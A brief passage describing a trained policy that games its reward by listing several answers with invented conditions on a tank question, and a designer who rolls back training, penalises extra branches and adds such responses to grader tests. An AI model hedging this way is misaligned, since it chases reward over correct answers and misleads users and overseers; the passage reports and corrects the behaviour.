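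The policy lists several answers instead of committing to one. For example, on a tank question that specifies an open drain, it writes "40 if the tap runs steadily, 42 if it starts slowly, 38 if the tank is warm". If its best answer has a 50% chance of being right and its list of three has a 75% chance of including the right one, committing earns an average reward of 0.5 and listing earns 0.6.

The designer returns to step 200, gives fully specified questions only one valid case, and subtracts 0.1 for each extra branch. An answer with invented conditions now gets no credit for them and loses 0.2 for the two extra branches. Before restarting, the designer adds several of these responses to the altered answers used to test the grader.
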